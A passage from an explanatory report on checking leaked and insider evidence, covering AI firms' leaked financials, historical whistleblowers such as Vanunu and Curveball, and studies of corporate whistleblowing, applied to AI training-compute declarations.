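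The Panama Papers are weaker evidence of evasion than the HSBC records because owning a shell company is legal. But even the HSBC records generally could not prove in court that someone had a hidden account, so Denmark had to drop cases when neither the taxpayer nor the Swiss authorities cooperated.

### Anthropic's draft prospectus

Leaks about AI developers are easier to check if the company later has to publish the same figures. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) describe a Reuters report of 29 September 2026 on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report of 20 October on a later draft. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. The public figures below come from Daily Sabah's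 *Anthropic's IPO* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

| Figure | Leaked drafts | Public filing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | more than $8 billion | $8.06 billion |
| Accounting charge, 2025 | $34 billion | $34.3 billion |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Net loss, first half of 2026 | $80.7 billion | $80.7 billion |
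| Computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | about $9.0 billion | $8.95 billion |

The match leaves little doubt that the drafts were genuine, but it does not independently confirm the figures, because Anthropic wrote both the drafts and the filing.

Readers could still draw the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. About $72 billion of the half-year loss was an accounting charge on Anthropic's debt that investors could convert into shares. The recorded value of this debt rose as the company's value rose. Freedom Bunker subtracted the charge, got a loss of about $8.7 billion, and concluded that Anthropic had lost more in six months than its operations had lost in all of 2025. But the public filing gives an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, so most of the $8.7 billion therefore came from other non-operating items.

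The size of Anthropic's computing commitments was harder to determine, even after the company published its prospectus. The first leaked draft put them at $518 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) uses $441 billion, while *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) reports a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion. The highest total includes contracts Anthropic can cancel, such as its SpaceX lease, which it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Anyone comparing a leaked total with an official one would first have to find out which contracts each includes.

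### OpenAI's accounts and forecasts

In June 2026 the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. The Financial Times reviewed the same documents, according to an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews, and OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI has postponed its share sale to 2027, so nobody can yet compare the accounts with a public prospectus.

OpenAI's reported operating loss of $20.92 billion is consistent with its revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of about $34 billion. The net loss was larger, at $38.53 billion. Someone familiar with the accounts told the Financial Times that the net loss would have been about $8 billion without a one-off charge of roughly $30 billion. But the accounts contain a charge of $41.55 billion, according to Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. For the totals to add up,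 other items outside the company's operations must have improved the result by about $24 billion. The operating loss is therefore a better guide than the $8 billion figure to what it cost to run OpenAI.

The accounts also give a clue about how OpenAI uses its computing power, which satellite images cannot. OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing at the time, $17.2 billion in 2025. Of this, $10.59 billion counted as research and development and $6.05 billion as the cost of serving customers, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed, the research payments would buy about 5.3 billion chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation on H100 chips, that is

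5.3 billion hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP,

or about 760 times the EU's threshold. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI may have paid a different price and some of the money may have bought other services. It also covers every experiment and training run in the year, so a regulator could not use it to work out the training compute of any one model.

Another OpenAI document raised doubts about a figure the company had given investors. In February 2026 OpenAI told them to expect computing costs of around $600 billion, but a presentation from July put the total at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Both numbers are forecasts, and OpenAI may have changed its plans or the period it was counting, so the 43 per cent increase does not show that the February figure was dishonest. To show that OpenAI had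 misled anyone, an investor would need an internal forecast from February or earlier that was already well above $600 billion.

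## Insiders who exposed hidden programmes or false claims

An insider, unlike a leaked document, can answer questions. She can explain what a number covers, say which records are missing and describe things that nobody wrote down. But she can misremember, guess about things she did not see, or lie. Anyone judging her account has to separate what she could see for herself from what she heard or inferred, and then look for evidence that does not depend on her word.

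### Germany's secret air force

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force. On 12 March 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article on German aviation by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer writing under a pen name. Its last page and a half described how the army was secretly building up an air force. The army was working with a special flight centre that the airline Lufthansa ran on the coast and had a hidden department at an aviation research institute near Berlin.

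Kreiser knew the industry well but did not work in the secret programme. He could identify some of the organisations involved, but he gave foreign governments no count of aircraft or pilots to compare with Germany's assurances that it had disarmed.

The German state itself confirmed the story. Ignoring the article risked further disclosures, but prosecuting the people responsible would amount to admitting it was true. The foreign ministry worried about upcoming disarmament talks, and prosecutors took two years to bring charges. At a closed trial in November 1931, officials from the defence and transport ministries testified that the information was correct and should have stayed secret. The court convicted Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, of betraying military secrets and sentenced each to 18 months in prison. It held that citizens owed loyalty to their country and could not denounce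 its treaty violations as they saw fit.

Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days before an amnesty freed him. The Nazis arrested him again in 1933 and sent him to a concentration camp. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938.

Deiseroth (2012), in *The Importance of Whistleblowing in the IAEA Safeguards System*, argues that Germany could not have started the Second World War without its illegal rearmament, so other governments should have taken Ossietzky's disclosures more seriously. But those governments may have learned little from the disclosures. At Ossietzky's trial, the defence wanted to prove that the activities he disclosed were already well known abroad, and the judges refused to hear any of its 19 witnesses. If the defence was right, other governments lacked the will to act on what they already knew.

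### Photographs from Dimona

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and says its reactor near Dimona is for research. Mordechai Vanunu was a technician there for about nine years, until 1985. He worked in an underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and he secretly took about 60 photographs. In 1986 he brought them to the Sunday Times in London.

The newspaper had published extracts from the forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, so it had good reason to check Vanunu's account. It showed the material to Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear bombs. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned Vanunu for two days. Both found the evidence convincing. Even a technician who had learned some nuclear chemistry from books could hardly have invented a whole plant whose equipment and procedures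 made sense to weapons specialists.

On 5 October 1986 the newspaper reported that Israel had between 100 and 200 warheads. The photographs showed equipment but not how much plutonium had passed through it, so the estimate relied on Vanunu's account of the plant's output, about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. At 4 kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 10 warheads a year, or 100 to 200 after 10 to 20 years.

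The reactor's power sets a limit on this output. A reactor of this type makes roughly 1 gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. If it runs at full power for 270 days a year, its official power of about 26 megawatts would give

26 × 270 × 1 gram ≈ 7 kilograms a year.

Making 40 kilograms a year would take almost 150 megawatts, so Israel would have had to enlarge the reactor greatly. The Federation of American Scientists later compared satellite images from 1971 and 2000 and found no new cooling towers. It concluded that the reactor's power had probably not risen much, and put production at about 20 kilograms a year. That would halve the estimate, to between 50 and 100 warheads.

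Vanunu may still have reported accurately what he saw. The plant could have been working through a backlog of old fuel during his years there, or he could have mistaken a week of high output for an average one. Israel also may not have made all its plutonium into warheads. Published estimates of its arsenal still range from 90 to 400 warheads.

Vanunu was already a prisoner when the story appeared. An Israeli agent had persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where the intelligence service Mossad drugged and abducted him. After a secret trial he spent 18 years in prison, nearly 12 of them in solitary confinement. As in Germany, the prosecution was further evidence that the secrets were real, but it did not confirm the number of warheads.

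### Hussein Kamel and Iraq's old weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A special commission, UNSCOM, and the IAEA checked whether it did. In early 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria in 1988 than its civilian laboratories could use. On 8 August that year, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan.

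Kamel's defection produced evidence before he had told the inspectors anything, presumably because Iraqi officials expected him to reveal what they were hiding. On 20 August they took an UNSCOM team to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family. The team found more than 100 metal trunks and boxes there, containing documents on every category of weapon, according to the IAEA. Iraq also admitted that it had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. American intelligence agencies had badly underestimated the programme.

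Kamel met the inspectors in Amman two days after the visit to the farm. According to UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File*, he told them that nothing remained of the biological weapons. He said that Iraq had also destroyed all its missiles but had kept the blueprints and moulds for making more, and that an elite guard unit was hiding two launchers. Asia Times Online's *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003) quotes a later page of the interview, where he says he ordered all the chemical weapons destroyed.

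Few people were in a better position to know than Kamel, but the inspectors had reasons to doubt him. He first said that Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons after inspections began, then moments later said it had done so before the inspectors came. One inspector told him that they had found no traces of the destruction. Kamel was also vague on technical points and could not remember whether Iraq had tested chemical warheads. Iraq had destroyed much of its stock in secret, so it could not easily prove that the weapons were gone.

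The defection became part of the American case against Iraq. President Bush mentioned Kamel in a speech in October 2002, the week Congress was due to vote on authorising war. The public learned what Kamel had said about the destruction only after Newsweek obtained the transcript, according to the American news programme Democracy Now!

American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had apparently destroyed its biological weapons soon after the Gulf War, and they found no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. Kamel had been largely right, but Iraq had kept its biological weapons factory at Al-Hakam until 1996, when UNSCOM supervised its destruction. His statement would therefore have been a poor reason to stop inspecting.

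Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon. Within days, gunmen from his own clan killed him.

### Curveball's mobile laboratories

In November 1999 an Iraqi named Rafid Ahmed Alwan arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he was a chemical engineer and had worked on mobile laboratories that made biological weapons. The Germans shared his account with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him under the code name Curveball. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council and said that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness's account (Prados, *The Record on Curveball*, 2007).

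Curveball had made up his story. His employer in Iraq had fired him in 1995, the year he said the project began. He claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. In 2011 he admitted he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.

A presidential commission investigated why so many apparent checks had failed. One reason was that American officials could not question the informant. The German service said he would refuse to speak to Americans and did not know English. The only American who met him before the war, in May 2000, found that he spoke English very well and seemed to have a hangover. Prados adds that this official was not sure the man was who he said he was.

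Each agency also assumed that somebody else was responsible for checking him. The DIA's collectors thought their job was to pass on his reports and let analysts decide whether to believe them, but the analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible. American contractors copied the laboratory he described and found that the design worked, but this did not show that Iraq had ever built it. The official intelligence estimate of October 2002 called him "credible", by which the analysts apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible. An ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that the analysts had reason to trust him.

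The estimate also made one source look like several by attributing the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. The other three had supplied only one report each. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. Another of the three took back his story after the war.

Finally, the story fitted what analysts already believed. They had underestimated Iraq's weapons before 1991 and did not want to do so again. When satellite images showed a wall across the route the trailers supposedly took, analysts suggested that the wall was a temporary structure that Iraq had put up to deceive them. When searches found no laboratories, analysts concluded that Iraq had hidden them well. By Bayes' rule, if finding a laboratory would have strengthened the claim, failing to find one should have weakened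 it.

Some officials objected. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said a German representative had warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. Drumheller said he passed this on to the agency's deputy director and raised the problem with its director the night before Powell's speech. Both men denied it. The commission could not settle who was right, but found that the criticism grew milder when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

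Curveball faced few consequences for inventing his story. He got permission to stay in Germany and later became a citizen. Before the war, a CIA officer had noticed that he became less helpful once he no longer needed help resettling.

American officials gave little weight to Kamel's statement, which contradicted what they expected, even though he had given the order he described. They believed Curveball's story, which matched their expectations, without being able to question him.

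### Blood tests at Theranos

Theranos, a California company, claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Investors once valued the company at about $9 billion. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, both recent graduates, joined in 2013 and saw how its own testing device, the Edison, performed.

A laboratory checks its machines by running samples whose correct results it knows. Cheung saw the Edison fail these checks repeatedly, and saw staff discard inconvenient readings as outliers until the rest looked acceptable. Laboratories must also take outside tests, in which an approved programme sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. Theranos ran such samples on both the Edison and commercial machines, got different results, and reported only those from the commercial machines. Cheung and Shultz could therefore show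 that patients might be getting wrong results, but they knew much less about what the company was telling its investors.

In March 2014 Shultz described the practice to New York State's health department under a false name, and an official replied that it sounded like cheating. He then sent his concerns to Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder. Her deputy answered with a scornful email, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left at about the same time. Both later talked to the Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou, whose first article on Theranos appeared in October 2015.

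In September 2015 Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Inspectors arrived within days. They could demand the laboratory's own quality-control records, so they did not have to rely on her word. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company later voided two years of Edison results and lost its laboratory's licence. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors after hearing Cheung testify.

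Lawyers for Theranos threatened to sue both of them. Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. He also fell out with his grandfather, former secretary of state George Shultz, a Theranos director who had sided with Holmes.

### A legal duty to report treaty violations

Cheung could turn to an agency that had the power to inspect her former employer. Someone who discovers a secret weapons programme can often report it only to their own government, which is running it. "Societal verification" is a proposal to give citizens the legal right and duty to report treaty violations to an international body.

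The physicist Leo Szilard suggested something similar in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University. Joseph Rotblat, who like Szilard had worked on the first atomic bomb, revived the idea after the Cold War. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, argues that technical inspection is unlikely ever to be completely effective. For other weapons, 90 to 95 per cent effectiveness is generally acceptable, but a few hidden nuclear bombs might let a state blackmail the world. Building or hiding them takes many specialists, though, any of whom could report it. He wanted every country that signed a disarmament treaty to make such reporting a duty under its own law, so that it would no longer count as treason.

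Other versions add rewards and protection. In 1961 Szilard proposed a tax-free award of $1 million. The accused government would pay it and get the money back if the information proved wrong. Rotblat worried that rewards might encourage false reports. In 1997 lawyers, scientists and disarmament specialists drafted a model treaty that would put the duty to report above secrecy laws and employment contracts. As Deiseroth describes it, the treaty would also give informants asylum in any member state if they were in danger at home, and let the treaty's agency spare violators who confessed before anyone else reported them.

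States have shown little interest in citizens' reporting. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause" on it. The IAEA has a whistleblower line, but Deiseroth points out that its stated purpose is to uncover fraud and misconduct in the agency's own work, with no mention of hidden nuclear material.

One objection is that most people feel loyal to their country. Rotblat admits that reporting on one's colleagues carries a stigma, and hopes that education can build a wider loyalty to mankind. He cites a 1958 poll in which at least half of respondents in each of six countries said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were more willing than others, at 84 per cent against 69. But respondents risked nothing by saying so, and all six countries were democracies. People may also reject the treaty itself.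 In Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim's *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, Rajagopalan writes that many people in developing countries see arms control as a tool of Western domination.

Fear is a stronger deterrent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, warns in *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) that most countries would treat such reports as espionage or treason. In the United States, passing on defence information without authorisation can mean ten years in prison. Rajagopalan thinks it may be irresponsible even to encourage people in some countries to take part. The Initiative dropped this part of the idea. It uses "societal verification" to mean the study of satellite images, social media and other public data, and does not want to ask citizens to become whistleblowers.

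Measures against false reports can make this fear worse. A government that planned to cheat could flood the inspectors with hoaxes until they stopped taking reports seriously. Rotblat suggests ignoring anonymous reports, investigating each informant before acting, and punishing deliberate lies. These rules would stop many hoaxes, but an honest engineer would have to give her name before anyone acted on her report, and she would risk punishment if an investigator thought she had lied. The 1997 draft would keep reports confidential, but only until the agency brought formal charges.

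The proposal is weakest in closed states, where it would be most useful. Rotblat considers Iraq under Saddam Hussein, which would face sanctions if it refused to join the treaty and would have to accept international monitoring offices if it joined. A few genuine reports would then be enough to start an investigation. But the police could watch who went into those offices, and asylum abroad helps only people who can get out, as Kamel did before he spoke to the inspectors in Jordan.

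Even in a democracy, an insider's report can fail because officials ignore it. Deiseroth describes an employee of the British company Matrix Churchill who wrote to the foreign secretary that the firm was exporting munitions equipment to Iraq. Civil servants ignored the letter for years.

### What outsiders could confirm

The insiders were most reliable about things they had handled or ordered themselves, such as Vanunu's plant, Cheung's control samples and the weapons that Kamel had Iraq destroy. The figure of 100 to 200 warheads was less reliable because it was an estimate for the whole programme based on what one technician had seen. People or records outside the insider's control eventually confirmed each true account, just as satellite photographs supported Oleg Penkovsky's reports about Soviet missiles. The only apparent confirmation of Curveball's claims about laboratories came from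 other unreliable sources.

Personal sacrifice is a poor test of an insider's honesty. Ossietzky and Vanunu went to prison for accurate disclosures, while Curveball gained a new home from false ones. But outsiders learned most of this only after deciding whether to believe them. Kamel probably died because he had defected, regardless of what he told the inspectors.

These cases are famous because an insider spoke up and the truth later came out, so they cannot show how often insiders speak up or how often they are right. Dimona is among them only because Vanunu, one of about 150 people with access to its underground plant, took its secrets to a newspaper. None of the others is known to have done so.

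## What studies of whistleblowing measure

To find out how often insiders expose false figures, researchers need cases chosen without regard to whether an insider was involved. American shareholder lawsuits provide such cases. When bad news makes a large company's share price fall, law firms almost automatically sue on behalf of the shareholders, so a serious fraud that comes to light nearly always leaves a court record, whoever exposed it.

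### Who detects fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 securities class actions from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. Further exclusions left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because companies settle such suits before a verdict. For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to work out who had started the events that brought the alleged fraud to light. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower.

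In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases (%) | Share weighted by size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17 | 17 |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14 | 14 |
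| Financial analysts | 21 | 14 | 16 |
| Press | 20 | 13 | 23 |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13 | 9 |
| Auditors | 16 | 11 | 7 |
| SEC | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Law firms | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Employees exposed as many frauds as the auditors and the SEC combined, although detecting fraud was not their job. They may have contributed to more, because an employee who secretly tipped off an analyst or a regulator would not appear in the table. The number for short sellers is less certain than the others. News coverage showed their role in only five of their 22 cases, and Dyck and colleagues inferred the rest from unusually heavy bets against each company in the months before its fraud came out.

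Employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds in healthcare (41 per cent), compared with 19 of 135 (14 per cent) elsewhere. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, and an American who exposes fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues allowed for regulation and for how many layers of management an industry typically has. But the healthcare figure is based on only 17 cases, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 22 to 64 per cent.

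Legal protection without a reward had no visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened employees' protection against dismissal for reporting fraud, yet their share of detections fell from 18 per cent before the law to 13 per cent after it. This is weak evidence that protection fails, because there were only 38 cases after the law, and two more detections by employees would have kept their share at 18 per cent. Auditors also became much more active, which lowers employees' share even if they report as often as before.

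### The frauds that nobody caught

All these percentages describe only frauds that were exposed, the same limitation Grimes faced when he estimated leak rates from exposed conspiracies. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how many frauds stay hidden by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which collapsed after the scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. They all needed new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, and journalists and short sellers also paid these companies special attention.

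Suppose that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. Then

share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients.

If, for example, frauds that began before the collapse came to light at 3 per cent of the former clients and 1 per cent of the other companies, the normal detection rate would be one third. The actual estimates ranged from 29 per cent, for frauds that auditors exposed, to 52 per cent, for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts. The researchers' best estimate is 33 per cent, with a confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. From this they calculate that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

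The first assumption looks reasonable, because Andersen's clients had been no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting before the collapse. The second assumption is surely too strong, but if some fraud at the former clients stayed hidden, the true detection rate is even lower than the estimate. On the other hand, nervous new auditors might have treated Andersen's defensible judgements as misstatements, which would make hidden fraud look more common than it was.

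If the one-third detection rate applied to the original 216 cases, about 430 similar frauds would have stayed hidden. Employees would then have exposed 26 of roughly 650 frauds, or 4 per cent. Yet Dyck and colleagues think few frauds, if any, are possible without several employees knowing. The absence of a whistleblower is therefore poor evidence that a company reports its figures honestly.

### Rewards and the latest figures

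The healthcare employees could claim rewards under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The Act dates from 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army in the Civil War. In the year to September 2025, whistleblowers filed 1,297 such suits, and settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion, both records, according to the Justice Department. Healthcare accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the total, according to Brown, LLC's *DOJ Reports Record $6.8 Billion in False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026).

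The government has not collected all of that money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The number of suits rose by about a third from 979 the year before. The increase could reflect more fraud, more willingness to report it or more lawyers looking for clients, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

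The SEC has run its own programme since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. These figures can't be used to calculate a reliable success rate, because two people sent about 12,000 of the tips and awards are usually for information from earlier years. Only 11 per cent of the tips were mainly about companies' disclosures and accounts.

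The awards vary widely from year to year. The SEC had awarded $255 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). It rejected all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, from Whistleblower Network News. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 total payouts were slightly above the previous year's, but the average award was the smallest in the programme's history. An employee deciding now whether to report a fraud would have trouble predicting what she might get.

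### Do whistleblowers deter misreporting?

A reward programme could prevent fraud even if it paid few people, because managers might fear that someone would report them. This effect is hard to measure because the Dodd-Frank rewards became available for almost all public companies at once. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used companies that already faced a similar threat as a comparison group. By 2010, 17 states and Washington, D.C., had false claims laws covering financial fraud. If a state pension fund owned shares in a company, an employee could claim a reward from the state for exposing false accounts. The Dodd-Frank rewards should therefore have changed less for these companies than for the others.

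Berger and Lee measured the likelihood of fraud with the F-score, which uses a company's financial data to estimate how likely it is to have manipulated its accounts. At companies newly exposed to rewards, this likelihood fell by 12 to 22 per cent relative to the comparison group. An earlier comparison supports this result, as companies' estimated likelihood of fraud fell by 11.5 per cent when they first came under the state laws. Berger and Lee found a larger effect where the rewards were more generous.

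The F-score is a rough proxy, however. In a 2023 study, Dyck and colleagues calculated it for large companies that Andersen had not audited. In 1998–2000, 41 per cent of them scored above the level that supposedly signals likely manipulation, but the SEC eventually took action over the accounts of fewer than 5 per cent. Even if the SEC caught only half of the offenders, most of the companies with high scores were probably innocent. Managers might also lower their scores by making their accounts more cautious, without committing any less fraud. Berger and Lee estimate that the Dodd-Frank rewards keep 1.9 per cent of large companies from committing fraud, but they assume that a 17 per cent fall in the score means 17 per cent less fraud.

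In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde found that misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at companies after an employee made an allegation, compared with similar companies. The effect lasted for at least two years after the year of the allegation. According to the watchdog group POGO, the sample consisted of 317 public companies whose employees had complained to the Labor Department of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. It therefore leaves out companies that listened to their whistleblowers and those that kept them quiet. Employees may also be most likely to complain when misreporting is at its worst, so some of the later fall might have happened anyway.

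Whistleblowers may also make punishment harsher. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) links their involvement to larger fines and longer prison sentences for guilty executives. Whistleblowers could have caused this by supplying better evidence, but people may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would be punished more heavily anyway.

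### Do rewards attract weak claims?

Critics of paying whistleblowers expect rewards to produce many baseless accusations. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested this with more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits from 1994 to 2012. American appeals courts bind only the lower courts in their own region, so three of their decisions had made whistleblowing more profitable in some regions but not in others. The researchers compared how the suits changed in the two groups of regions.

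Whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more suits where the rewards had grown. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5 per cent longer, which suggests that it saw more worth investigating. The share of suits that the department joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 per cent. According to an earlier version of the study (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos 2019), 30 per cent of suits usually ended in a settlement. If the extra suits had all been worthless, that share would have fallen to 28 per cent rather than risen, because 107 suits would have produced the same 30 settlements as 100.

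Settlements are an imperfect test of a claim's merit. One of the three decisions gave whistleblowers more power to negotiate them, so some of the increase may come from stronger bargaining. An investigation can also take a long time because the claim is confusing. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger rewards mostly attract baseless claims.

Another worry is that rewards will lead employees to go straight to the government before the company can correct itself. About half of the whistleblowers had reported internally first, and Dey and colleagues found no drop in this share when rewards grew. But their data cannot show how many employees reported a problem internally and never sued, so rewards might still have affected how companies resolve problems in private.

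### Reports inside the company

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports that employees of more than 1,000 public American companies had made through internal reporting systems. Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements, according to an article by the researchers on the website of NAVEX, which runs the systems and supplied the data.

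A company whose staff report more problems can face fewer lawsuits, even if it had more problems to begin with. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 80 of them, while another has 60 and its staff report 15. If managers fix every reported problem, the first company has 20 left that could end in court and the second has 45, so the first will probably be sued less. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, interpret a high number of reports in much this way, as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

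The study does not prove that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits. Good managers may both earn their employees' trust and avoid breaking the law, so companies with more reports would face fewer lawsuits even if nobody acted on the reports. Many reports concern harassment or theft, and staff who readily report a colleague for stealing may hesitate to accuse the finance director of inventing revenue. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, also had a commercial interest in the result.

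The finding also makes the number of reports a poor figure to put in a declaration. If regulators treated a low number as a good sign, managers would have a reason to discourage reporting.

### What happens to whistleblowers

The best-known statistic on retaliation, 82 per cent, comes from only 17 cases, those in which Dyck and colleagues could name the employee who exposed the fraud. In 14 of them, the employee said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities cut. Dyck and colleagues could not always tell whether this happened before or after the employee exposed the fraud, and some employees may have exposed it in revenge for a dismissal. In ten other cases the employee stayed anonymous, presumably to avoid the same treatment.

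Dey and colleagues had a much larger sample, of up to 1,168 whistleblowers. In their lawsuits, more than a third said the company had fired them, about 16 per cent reported harassment, 10 per cent threats and 6 per cent demotion. Only 21 per cent of the cases involved no retaliation. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own accounts, and people suing a company have some reason to describe its behaviour unfavourably.

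Records of whistleblowers' later careers show better outcomes. The researchers found profiles for 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, they had a new job within about a year. The new job was as good as the old one or better for 52 per cent and worse for 10 per cent, while 21 per cent became self-employed. After about eight years, 42 per cent were working in a different industry. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a public profile, so this group probably did better than most whistleblowers.

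In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They were more likely to face court judgments over debts, mainly at first, but no more likely to go bankrupt or divorce. The costs fell mostly on ordinary employees, and managers seemed to lose little.

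"Income" here means the median income of the neighbourhood where the person lived. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would show no loss, so the real losses could be much larger. The measure also leaves out legal bills like the one Tyler Shultz's parents paid after he spoke out about Theranos.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a company can fire someone who then finds a good job elsewhere. Surveys and lawsuits about retaliation capture the firing, while career records capture the new job. Someone deciding whether to speak up may care more about the firing, because she has to pay her rent during the year before the new job. Neither kind of evidence covers people who expected worse treatment and kept quiet.

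Dey and colleagues estimate that the average reward for a whistleblower is about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. But few whistleblowers receive anything close to the average. If only the 30 per cent of suits that settle bring a reward, those rewards would average about $470,000, and the other 70 per cent of whistleblowers would get nothing.

### From company accounts to training compute

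Most of these findings come from frauds involving money, which may be easier for insiders to recognise than a false figure for training compute. Engineers who train a model usually know how many chips it used and for how long, so they can calculate the total in minutes. But to recognise a false declaration, they also have to know what their employer declared. A public company publishes its accounts, so its bookkeepers can compare them with their own records. A compute figure may go only to a regulator. The engineers would then know the true number, the compliance staff would know the declared one, and perhaps only a few managers would see both. If the developer or regulator showed the declaration to the staff who trained the model, many more people could notice a false figure.

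Omissions would be harder to notice. Staff at an unlisted data centre know that it exists but may not know that it is missing from a list. If a developer splits its training across several sites or teams, each engineer sees only part of the total.

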